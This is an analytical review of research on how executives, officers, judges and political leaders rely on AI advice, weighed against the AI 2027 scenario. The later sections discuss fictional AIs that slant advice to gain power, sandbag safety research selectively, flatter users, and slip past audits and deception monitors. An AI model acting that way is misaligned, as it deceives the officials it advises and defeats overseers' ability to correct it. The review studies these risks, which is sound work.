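In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders describe an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. They showed participants recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price in a month's time. Half could then question ChatGPT, and the other half discussed the share with their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their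 forecasts improved.

The managers and executives who took part had to forecast another company's share price. Executives often have to estimate an uncertain number after hearing advice, but few of them make this kind of forecast at work, and no participant's business depended on the answer.

The finding about accuracy is weak because the study covered only one share and one month, so a single closing price determined which group had done better. Suppose the price starts at $100, the peer group's average forecast is $103 and the ChatGPT group's is $109. The peer group is closer if the price ends below $106, but if it ends above that, the ChatGPT group is closer and the same behaviour looks like good judgement. A volatile share can easily move that far in a month. Adding participants would not help, because they would all be forecasting the same price.

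The changes in optimism and confidence do not depend on the closing price, so they are more reliable. They also fit the overconfidence that Shaw and Nave found. But both changes could be specific to Nvidia, and people discussing a falling share with ChatGPT might have become more pessimistic.

The comparison with peers raises a separate problem. People with different forecasts tend to move towards the middle when they talk to each other, which often reduces error even if none of them knows much about the subject. People who consult ChatGPT all hear from the same system, so any bias it has will push them in the same direction. The experiment may therefore show the advantage of several advisers over one. A fairer test would compare ChatGPT with a single human adviser and include people who reconsidered their forecast alone.

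The experiment does not measure overreliance. Participants talked freely with ChatGPT, so someone who asked why the share might fall would have read a different answer from someone who asked for a prediction. A participant could also have become more optimistic than ChatGPT's answers were.

The results appeared in *Harvard Business Review*, a management magazine that does not peer-review its articles. The number of participants is nearly 300 in the article's summary but more than 300 in its opening. The results are a good reason to repeat the experiment with many shares over many months, but they do not establish that ChatGPT makes executives worse at forecasting.

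### Soldiers and officers

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries in 2022. The phrase "national security contexts" in the paper's subtitle describes the task, not the respondents. The samples from China and Russia included only adults in cities.

Respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. They then usually received a recommendation from a team member, which the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also said that the adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still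 going through it. The AI was only a label on a recommendation, so it gave no reasons and respondents could not question it.

Members of the public changed their answers more often when the recommendation came from an AI, especially one said to have been tested extensively. Horowitz and Kahn liken the pattern of automation bias to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident and those who know more judge it better.

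#### Cadets compared with the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
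| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated rate of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's right answer, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues emphasise the figures of 9.0% and 3.9%. These understate how often people gave in to wrong advice, because the totals include trials with correct advice. The third row uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice results, and knowledge and opinions of AI. By either measure, the cadets switched to wrong answers less than half as often as the public.

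They also conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and call this algorithm aversion, but the figures do not clearly support that. The AI was right on about half of the trials, so the 45% of all trials counted as rejections of right advice are about nine in ten of those with right advice. Many of these people had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change. The paper describes an analysis limited to trials on which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the analysis seems to have included other trials too. The AI gave advice on about four trials in nine, so 702 people with five easier aircraft each would produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice of any kind, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

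This problem doesn't undermine the finding about wrong advice. The cadets were better at the task, so wrong advice probably contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to abandon a right answer.

Why the cadets did better is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI, which every cadet receives, helped, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets differed from the public in other ways. They were all at an American academy, 72% were men (compared with 43% of the public sample), and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey.

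The cadets responded more to whether the adviser was described as well tested than to whether it was an AI. They changed 8.5% of their answers when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the matched public made no such distinction. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better judgement about when to trust a system. However, they assigned the descriptions at random, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other. Favouring it therefore did not help the cadets tell right advice from wrong, though favouring well-tested advisers would help in an army whose test results were informative.

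Unlike generals, the cadets were about 23 years old and had no command experience. They received a small amount of course credit for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. The experiment also could not measure mistakes caused by a system's failure to raise an alarm. Such mistakes may matter more to senior commanders, who depend on others to decide what reaches them.

#### Serving personnel and senior officers

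In a larger study that came closer to real operations, researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The two experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

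These results point towards underreliance, but someone may refuse a strike because too many civilians would die, even if they believe the system has identified the target correctly. Comparing these responses with responses to the same recommendation from a human analyst would separate this reason from distrust of the algorithm. If explanations made people accept more recommendations in general, as they did in several experiments with laypeople, they would reduce aversion but could also increase overreliance.

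In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for senior posts, about AI in strategic decisions. In a conjoint experiment, the officers judged descriptions of a system whose features he varied at random. The participants and the subject are both close to high-level decision-making, but the experiment measured what officers would trust, not how they used advice. Jones and colleagues' experiment with students showed how far trust and use of advice can differ.

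Senior officers can also cause overreliance without deferring to an AI themselves. Kahn and colleagues point out that if soldiers trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because standing procedures require it, the people who wrote the procedures are at fault. To show how such choices matter, they cite Lavender, an Israeli system that generates possible targets. They write that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. An experiment on individual operators would miss such a decision. Rejecting an accurate system can also be disastrous. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

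### Judges

Judges are the only group here whom researchers have observed using an LLM in real cases. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant for trial courts in Pakistan. It used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and searched about 129,000 court opinions and statutes for passages relevant to each question. It cited these passages in footnotes, which judges could open to check the answer.

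The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, beginning in March 2024. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. The judges had 11.5 years of experience on average and decided about 115 cases a month.

Training greatly increased use. Judges who received it logged in about 56 times more than those without JudgeGPT, compared with 10 times more for judges who had access but took only the general course. Mehmood and colleagues sorted the judges' messages by the role they gave JudgeGPT. In nearly 60%, the judge sought information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have decided the outcome and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, which the researchers call substantive delegation, the judge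 asked JudgeGPT to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance.

The last figure is the most worrying, but it is the share of messages that delegate a decision, which cannot show how often judges accepted errors. A judge may ask for a decision, disagree with it and write a different ruling. Another may ask only what the law requires and accept a wrong answer that settles the case.

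The study's measures of quality cannot do so either. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly where more judges had received JudgeGPT with training, but people appeal for many reasons, and a losing party may not notice a legal mistake. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, though they can take years. An LLM also compared opinions that each judge had written before and after the experiment. It rated the later opinion better 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and training, and 42% of the time for judges without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with its ratings about as often as they agreed with each other. But good writing can hide a bad decision, as it did in the BCG experiment.

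Mehmood and colleagues also report that courts resolved more cases. In a district at the median, about 20% of judges were in the first group to receive JudgeGPT with training, and the estimated gain was 6.3%. If those judges produced all of it, each resolved nearly a third more cases:

gain per trained judge = 6.3% ÷ 0.20 = 31.5%

This is surprisingly large for a tool that they opened fewer than 60 times in the first 40 weeks. Participation was voluntary, so the share of trained judges in a district depended partly on how many had signed up. Districts where more judges signed up may have been improving for other reasons, although the researchers found little sign of this in earlier years.

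The training may have reduced the risk of overreliance. It warned judges about invented citations and taught them to check sources. Trained judges also asked JudgeGPT fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify, and used it more to improve and summarise text. Researchers could test for overreliance directly by checking whether the precedents cited in a sample of judgments exist and support the points made, then comparing error rates between judges with and without JudgeGPT.

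#### Risk scores and American judges

Before LLMs, courts in several countries gave judges statistical scores that estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on these tools and finds very modest effects on decisions. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect, and the review finds no evidence that judges use the scores as a shortcut. Judges may respond differently to an LLM because, unlike a score, it can offer arguments and draft the whole ruling.

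*From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 US federal judges reported using at least one AI tool, and 30% reported using AI for legal research. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* describes what appears to be the same survey, in which 38% used AI tools from the legal database Westlaw and about 29% used ChatGPT. Forty-five percent said their court administration had provided no training. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, and the figures do not measure how judges treated the tools' answers.

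An advisory committee of judges, lawyers and academics in New York's state courts has concluded that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. *From Process to Evidence* notes that the committee also recommends checking AI output independently before relying on it. The separation between drafting and judgment is hard to enforce because a draft contains reasons, and a judge who finds them persuasive may not look for others.

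### How near the studies come

| Study | Participants | Adviser | Decision | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Managers and executives | ChatGPT | A share-price forecast | Optimism, confidence and accuracy |
| Kahn and colleagues | Military cadets | A recommendation labelled as AI | Identifying aircraft in seconds | Changes of answer after right and wrong advice |
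| Study quoted by Schneier on Security | Israeli military personnel | A replica of a targeting system | Combat decisions in an experiment | The system's effect on those decisions |
| Lushenko | Officers at war colleges | Descriptions of AI systems | None | Stated trust |
| Mehmood and colleagues | Trial judges | A chatbot built on GPT-4 | Real court cases | Use, cases resolved, appeals and writing |

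Kahn and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong advice, but their participants were students and the advice did not come from an LLM. The two chatbot studies had more senior participants but did not measure how often they accepted wrong answers. These studies therefore don't show how often executives or judges accept wrong advice from an LLM, so the two groups can't be compared with laypeople and doctors on this measure.

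### Whether elites respond to experiments as the public does

Political scientists have faced the same shortage of senior participants, and many have tested theories about leaders on ordinary citizens. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Joshua Kertzer examined how much this matters by collecting experiments run on both political elites and a sample of the public or another easily recruited group. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers, according to Guntermann and Lenz.

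For each pair, Kertzer compared the effect of the experimental change on the two groups:

elite-public gap = effect on elites − effect on the public

Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* reports that only 19 of 162 gaps between elites and the public (11.7%) were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The finding held up in many of their further tests. Kertzer also found that elites and the public held similar views on foreign policy after accounting for demographics. In an abstract excerpt quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he argues that many gaps in attitudes reflect who the elites are rather than their expertise.

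Later experiments support a similar conclusion. Bram ran five with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found that all the groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance.

However, a gap that is not statistically significant may still be large, because elite samples are usually small. Suppose a change in the scenario shifts the public's answers by 10 percentage points and politicians' answers by 5. With 1,000 members of the public and 100 politicians in each arm, and answers split about evenly, researchers would detect this 5-point gap only about one time in ten. The low share of significant gaps therefore shows that large gaps are not typical, but there could still be many moderate ones.

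Kertzer's method also compares the effects of experimental changes, not the groups' baseline behavior. For example, explanations might raise acceptance of wrong advice by five percentage points among both ministers and the public, even if ministers initially accepted 20% of it and the public 80%. Peez treats effects and baseline behavior as separate questions in a paired experiment on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which included 253 US executive staffers and tested their attitudes and decisions.

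Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue, by contrast, that experience in making important decisions changes how people judge. If so, results from students or online participants could mislead even when they are similar to leaders in age, education and income. Some evidence on AI advice fits this view. The most experienced radiologists in the 2023 mammogram study resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors, and West Point cadets resisted them better than members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets had training but little experience, and radiologists can compare their readings with later test results. A minister may wait years to learn whether a policy was a mistake, and may never learn what the alternative would have achieved.

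The two positions can be reconciled. Political experience may do little to change how someone reacts to a foreign policy scenario, even though years of reading scans help a radiologist spot a bad suggestion. Overreliance depends on whether a leader knows enough about the particular question to notice that the answer is wrong. Kertzer's experiments on political behaviour do not test this.

### Leaders who consult chatbots

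The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes the kind of question he asks: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* reports that the remarks drew criticism and that his spokesperson said he did not use sensitive information.

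This is good evidence that a head of government consults chatbots, but it does not show that he defers to them. Showing that would require knowing what he thought before he asked, what the chatbot answered and what he then decided. Showing overreliance would also require knowing that the answer was wrong. His account suggests that he forms a view first and then looks for objections to it, which is more cautious than asking what to do. But a second opinion is less independent when the question already includes the first, as Everett and colleagues' trial with clinicians showed.

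Politicians also choose what they disclose. A leader who uses ChatGPT has a reason to appear in control of it and to keep quiet about copying its answers. Interviews will therefore tend to reveal harmless uses, and the absence of admissions is weak evidence of how often leaders defer to it.

Senior commanders now receive another kind of AI output. Kahn and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war against Iran. Maven combines image recognition with other data to identify targets, and it reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The reports establish that the system was important and saved time, but not whether commanders used that time to question its output or to approve more strikes.

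## Whether the findings carry over to leaders advised by stronger systems

If an AI system's advice were usually good, government leaders could come to depend on it and approve its recommendations with little thought. The system might then gain influence over the government without having to out-argue anyone in it. Nobody has tested this claim, which concerns systems much stronger than the chatbots in the experiments. The best-known account of how it might happen is a fictional scenario written as a forecast.

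### The advisers in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagine an American company called OpenBrain that builds increasingly capable AI systems. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to reach human level, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and government leaders come to depend on an AI with hidden goals.

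The dependence begins inside OpenBrain, which in mid-2027 starts to use a system called Agent-3 for strategic decisions, such as how to allocate resources and deal with the government. Staff are sceptical at first, but they defer to it more as it builds a good record on short-term decisions. It also tends to tell people what they want to hear, which makes it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to judge.

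"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which, by December 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to a much stronger system, Agent-5. Most people with access use it for hours every day, and within a few months it is set to become "a trusted advisor to most senior government officials". Agent-5 acts to gain power for itself and its predecessor. It slants its advice, plays down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests, and arranges favours between politicians. By mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

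In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe an AI, Agent-5, that does ordinary lobbying. They deliberately avoid claiming that an AI could talk anyone into anything, and they argue that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist. Many officials in the scenario already believe that the system is safe, and its advice is better and faster than anyone else's. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that the team "weakly" predicts superhuman persuasion, and that the scenario would change little without it.

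The forecast therefore depends heavily on how readily officials would come to rely on a good adviser. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario, but it includes no measurements of how leaders respond to advice. Experiments on overreliance are some of the closest available evidence.

### What critics dispute

In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms argues that the scenario makes Donald Trump too sane and predictable by implying that he "defers to advisors". However, Harms doesn't expect less deference to protect the government. He predicts that systems as capable as Agent-5 would use extraordinary powers of persuasion to win people over, especially leaders. His version requires less deference from leaders but a much more persuasive AI, and experiments with current chatbots can't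 show whether an AI could be that persuasive.

The fictional president is also less trusting than this objection suggests, and much of his deference is to the company that sells the AI. In August 2027 he worries that the AIs may be flattering him before betraying him, as people have done, and OpenBrain reassures him that it has tested its systems extensively. Later, when China offers concessions in return for a pause, the company's leaders ask him why they should stop while they are winning, and he agrees to continue.

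Kokotajlo has accepted part of this criticism. In a comment quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, he described the government in the scenario as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists, and said the team was working on a version with a competent government. This narrows the original forecast to what could happen to a government that fails to protect its own judgement.

As a remedy, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in a July 2025 essay that leaders should have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo (2025) republished the essay with his replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. The leaders' AI could be somewhat weaker than the system trying to influence them, because it would only have to help them examine that system's claims. Buterin thinks it would be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and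 company staff who make the main decisions, and says many such people already feel comfortable consulting several AIs.

Kokotajlo replies that no such assistant would exist in time. In the racing ending, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. No American rival has systems that are both trustworthy and nearly as capable as OpenBrain's, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese system.

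Other critics question this lack of rivals. *AI 2027 Response* argues that companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind would probably remain significant and have their own political influence, and Harms expects no company to have a clear lead. Officials could then consult another company's system, but it might make the same mistakes. Abram Demski points out in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden adds that several AIs with bad goals might cooperate against humans. Buterin's remedy therefore depends on how independent the second opinion is. Participants in the car-price experiment treated matching verdicts from the same model as if they were independent, so leaders may not notice when two opinions have the same source.

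A more basic disagreement is whether such powerful advisers will exist. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policy changes. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, which would make claims about what it cannot do irrelevant. User experiments can't settle this dispute because they are relevant only to what leaders would do if they had a very capable adviser.

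### From a quiz to a government

Experiments differ from government in several ways, and some of the differences push in opposite directions.

#### Policy without an answer key

In most of the experiments, researchers know the right answer and can tell participants when they are wrong. Ministers often do not find out about their mistakes, so they have fewer chances to learn when their adviser is unreliable. In this respect the experiments understate the problem, especially those that gave participants feedback.

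People seem less willing to follow a machine on questions they regard as subjective, and ChatGPT's advice did not significantly change how much participants gave to charity. Leaders usually have firm views about what a policy should achieve, so they may reject recommendations that a quiz participant with no opinion would accept.

But policy questions also contain factual ones, and a leader can keep control of the goals while depending on an AI for the facts. Suppose a minister will support sanctions if they cost the economy less than 0.5% of its output. The AI estimates 0.3%, but the true cost would be 0.8%. The minister then makes the wrong choice without giving up any principle or feeling that the AI made the decision. Experiments with factual questions are probably a better guide to this kind of influence than to whether a minister would let an AI choose the goal.

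#### Higher stakes

Most participants earned no more than a few dollars, while a leader's mistake can kill people or end a career. In several experiments, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they were rewarded for accuracy, which suggests that the experiments overstate how often leaders would follow wrong advice.

The effect could reverse with a better adviser. High stakes make it more valuable to catch an error, but they also make it riskier to ignore an adviser that is usually right. Leaders also have to consider blame, since a minister who overrules a respected system and turns out to be wrong may be blamed more than one who followed it.

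#### Staff, rivals and institutions

Participants usually worked alone, whereas a head of government has civil servants, political opponents, courts and journalists to point out mistakes. This is probably the clearest reason to think the experiments overstate the danger to a state.

The protection depends on whether these people judge independently. Suppose that a harmful proposal needs approval from five officials, and that each would accept the AI's bad advice 80% of the time. If they decide independently:

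chance that all five approve = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

The proposal then has about a one-in-three chance of approval, even though each official is as compliant as the quiz participants. But if all five ask the same AI and find the same argument convincing, the chance could be close to 80%. *AI 2027* describes something like the second case, because Agent-5 advises Congress, the cabinet and the military at the same time.

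The BCG experiment suggests that staff may also pass on errors in AI-written briefings that read well. The minister might then act on an AI's mistake without using a chatbot.

#### Months of use

Most of the experiments lasted less than two hours. Over several months, a leader might learn what an adviser does badly, which would reduce overreliance. The leader might also stop checking the advice because nothing had gone wrong.

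Whether a leader's reliance grows or shrinks over time depends largely on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose a leader receives ten recommendations a week and later discovers half of the wrong ones. If the adviser is wrong half the time, the leader discovers two or three mistakes every week. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the leader discovers one about every ten weeks, and the good advice in between is a sound reason to trust it. Short experiments therefore probably overstate long-term reliance on poor advisers and understate it on good ones.

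*AI 2027* predicts in a footnote that ordinary users will at first be reluctant to let an AI buy things without asking, but will come to allow small purchases as the systems prove reliable. A leader could similarly start by letting an AI manage a diary and later rely on it for policy, although a good record on easy tasks is weak evidence of how it will perform on hard ones.

Long use may also weaken the alternatives to the system's advice. Officials who stop preparing their own forecasts may lose the ability to do so, and a department may not replace the analysts who leave. None of the experiments ran long enough to measure either effect.

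#### Little time and a habit of delegating

If leaders respond to time pressure as Shaw and Nave's participants did, a crisis would make it harder for them to find a better answer when they reject bad advice, but would not make them more likely to defer to AI.

Delegation is harder to compare with the experiments. Leaders already approve many proposals they have no time to study, so their skill lies partly in choosing whom to trust. This makes heavy reliance on an AI more likely than in an experiment where people could solve the problem themselves. But the baseline is also different, because without AI a leader would depend on human advisers, who make mistakes too. If human staff were wrong on 10% of questions and the leader accepted 90% of their errors, nine decisions in 100 would go wrong. A more accurate AI could reduce that number even if the leader questioned it less.

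### An adviser that is usually right

The largest difference between the experiments and the case of leaders advised by stronger systems is how often the adviser is wrong. Researchers often make the AI give wrong answers to half of the questions. A government would probably soon stop using a system that was wrong this often.

Take two invented advisers, each of which makes 1,000 recommendations:

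accepted errors = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones followed

| Invented data | Adviser wrong half the time | Adviser wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 20 |
| Share of wrong recommendations followed | 80% | 95% |
| Accepted errors | 400 | 19 |

People follow a higher share of the better adviser's errors, so by the usual measure they overrely on it more. But they accept only 19 errors from it, compared with 400 from the other adviser. Overreliance can therefore be high by this measure even when it does very little harm.

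#### When deference is reasonable

Deferring to the better adviser is also sensible. Suppose each recommendation answers a yes-or-no question that the leader would get right 80% of the time alone, and that the leader's errors are unrelated to the adviser's. If *h* is the leader's accuracy and *a* is the adviser's:

chance that the adviser is right when they disagree = a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

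The adviser that is right 98% of the time is right in about 92% of disagreements (0.196 ÷ 0.212), and the adviser that is right half the time is right in 20% of them. A leader who knew these figures and had no other information should side with the better adviser in every disagreement and ignore the worse one. In many of the experiments, participants followed an adviser that deserved little trust, often with no way to know this. Leaders would have a much better reason to follow a system with a long and accurate record.

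The calculation assumes the leader has no special knowledge about the question. A foreign minister who has just spoken to another country's president may know something the AI does not, and should then give more weight to their own view.

#### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Checking finds fewer errors per hour as an adviser improves. Suppose one adviser makes 500 errors in 1,000 recommendations and a better one makes 20. If a proper check takes two hours and catches half of the errors, checking all 1,000 recommendations would take 2,000 hours. It would catch 250 of the worse adviser's errors, or one every eight hours, but only ten of the better adviser's, or one every 200 hours. An overworked department could reasonably decide to spend the time on something else.

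Warnings also become less informative. Suppose that a leader's staff raise doubts about 50% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

| Invented data | Adviser wrong half the time | Adviser wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about wrong recommendations | 250 | 10 |
| Doubts about right recommendations | 50 | 98 |
| Share of doubts that are justified | 83% | 9% |

The staff are equally perceptive in both cases. But with the better adviser, nine in ten of their doubts are mistaken, so the leader has reason to pay less attention to those doubts, and the staff may stop raising them. Harms similarly expects many warning signs to be so ambiguous that people in power learn to ignore them. In the scenario, OpenBrain has tools to detect when an AI is thinking about deception, but they give so many false alarms that managers can dismiss the real ones.

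#### How close the experiments come

No experiment in this literature tests an adviser that is right 98% of the time over many months, and the 95% figure for how often leaders follow its advice is invented. The closest evidence suggests less deference, since dermatology physicians often rejected correct answers from CORA, which gave the right answer about seven times in eight.

However, the physicians had no long record of the system's past advice to go on. They were also specialists answering questions in their own field, while a head of government has to decide about energy, defence and public health. The mammogram experiment, which began with ten correct suggestions, comes closer to showing how a good record affects reliance. But it had no comparison group without those suggestions, so it can't show how much of the reliance was due to them.

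### Random errors and chosen errors

An error rate of 2% is reassuring only if the errors are spread roughly at random across decisions. An adviser with its own goals could give excellent advice on ordinary matters and bad advice on the few decisions that affect its power.

Suppose that 980 of the 1,000 recommendations concern routine matters and the other 20 concern the adviser itself, such as who may inspect it, whether it controls weapons and when people may switch it off. Suppose also that a mistake on a routine matter does 1 unit of harm and a mistake on one of the 20 does 500.

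| Invented data | Routine errors accepted | Critical errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong half the time at random, followed 80% | 392 | 8 | 4,392 |
| Wrong 2% of the time at random, followed 95% | 18.6 | 0.4 | 209 |
| Wrong 2% of the time, only on critical matters, followed 95% | 0 | 19 | 9,500 |

The last two advisers have the same error rate and the same follow rate, but the one that chooses where to be wrong does about 45 times as much damage as the other, and more than twice as much as the adviser that is wrong half the time. The adviser that is wrong half the time would do the most damage if critical decisions mattered less than about 36 times as much as routine ones.

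Leaders would probably examine critical decisions more closely, so they might accept less of this advice. If they accepted only half of it, the loss would be 5,000, still far more than from random errors. The loss therefore depends mostly on how often leaders follow advice on the few decisions with the largest consequences, and the average follow rate over all decisions is a poor estimate of this.

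An ordinary audit could miss the difference. If inspectors checked 50 of the 1,000 recommendations at random and recognised every error, they would find one error on average from either of the 2% advisers. To tell the two apart, they would need to look at which decisions the errors affected or check every critical decision. They would also need to know the right answers for the critical decisions, which are likely to be among the hardest to judge.

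#### Errors that gather where nobody can check

An AI's errors can be concentrated in dangerous places even if it has no plan. *AI 2027* describes how training could cause this. Researchers can reward honesty on well-defined technical tasks because they can tell true answers from false ones. On questions they cannot check, they may reward answers that only seem honest. Agent-3, an AI in the scenario, therefore passes honesty tests in machine learning but tells people what they want to hear about politics and philosophy.

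A leader who judged Agent-3 by its record on checkable questions would overestimate its reliability on questions that can't be checked. But flattery limits the AI's influence, because an adviser that always agrees with the leader can't change the leader's mind. Such an adviser could still do harm by making the leader more certain of a bad idea.

Agent-4 deliberately does poor work, but only on the small part of safety research that might expose it or bring it under control. It does most of its other research well. The forecast therefore assumes that the AI can recognise which tasks threaten it and fail at them without appearing to. The user experiments provide no evidence about whether an AI could do this, only about how people might respond.

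Jones and colleagues came fairly close to testing that response, because some of their students used a chatbot that argued for the right answer four times and then for a wrong one. This resembles an adviser that earns a person's trust before misleading them. But the researchers chose which answer the chatbot would defend, and the fifth question had no greater consequences than the others.

Advice can also mislead without containing a false statement. Agent-5 leaves some arguments underdeveloped, and a leader who checked every sentence might find nothing wrong. Most of the experiments score answers as right or wrong, so they would not detect this kind of influence.

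#### Whether anyone would notice

Tom Davidson, replying to Kokotajlo in the same discussion, proposed a way to detect selective failure. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising projects to defend people against dangerous technology, and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI had left out an excellent idea, that would be evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it to stop.

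Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the omission meant. He thinks OpenAI would spend more on preventing a concentration of power if it cared enough about the problem, but outsiders do not treat its failure to do so as proof of bad intent, because they disagree about what the company should do. An AI could similarly fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the ones that would stop it.

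Finnveden answered that a company has more power over its own AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. He argued that if the whole company wanted the work done, it could have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo conceded that this would be different, but said he had been imagining managers who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who did not. They therefore agree that people with authority might catch deliberate errors if they were suspicious enough to look for them. A long record of good advice would make those people less likely to be suspicious.

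The scenario also includes a test that does not require people to know the right answer. Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and finds that they do better at some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to fail on purpose. Researchers report the result, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to continue using the system. Like the people who noticed a flaw in an assistant's response and kept it anyway, the committee learns of the problem but does not act on it.

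### The case that leaders would defer more

Participants in the experiments had several reasons for caution that leaders might lack. Many saw frequent errors, some had read a warning, and most had no history with the adviser. A substantial share still accepted wrong answers. A leader whose adviser had been right for a year would have more reason to trust it and fewer signs that it could be wrong. Seniority does not clearly protect against overreliance. Elites and the public react similarly in most political experiments, and executives who used ChatGPT became more confident in their forecasts.

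The experiments did not include the pressure of competition. Participants lost only a little time when they stopped to check an answer, whereas a government that does so may fear that a rival will get ahead. In the scenario, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, so they set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of decisions. Alexander argues that a country would hardly dare to delay automating its economy by more than a year if its rival were moving ahead.

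JD Vance, the American vice president, has expressed a similar concern. In an interview quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, he was asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who said he had read the scenario, replied that he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. He was talking about stopping AI development rather than following an AI's advice, but a leader who fears falling behind may also be reluctant to give up a useful adviser or wait for someone to check its work.

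An AI adviser could also influence a minister who rarely follows its recommendations. If it prepares the list of options, it could leave out any that conflict with its goals. The minister could then reject the option it recommends and still choose another that serves those goals, so a low follow rate would not show that the adviser had little influence.

### The case that leaders would defer less

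Quiz participants had little reason to disagree with the chatbot. They often knew nothing about the subject, had taken no public position on it, and would have given many of the same wrong answers without it. A leader, by contrast, has made promises, depends on a party and has to defend decisions in public. Leaders may therefore reject accurate advice that conflicts with these commitments, as often happens to economists and scientists who advise governments.

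Experiments with professionals support this to some extent. Doctors rejected a good deal of correct advice, and Israeli military personnel were reluctant to follow a targeting system, particularly when many civilians might die. Results from quizzes about sports cars or planets are likely to be less informative about a decision the more it resembles one that people feel personally responsible for.

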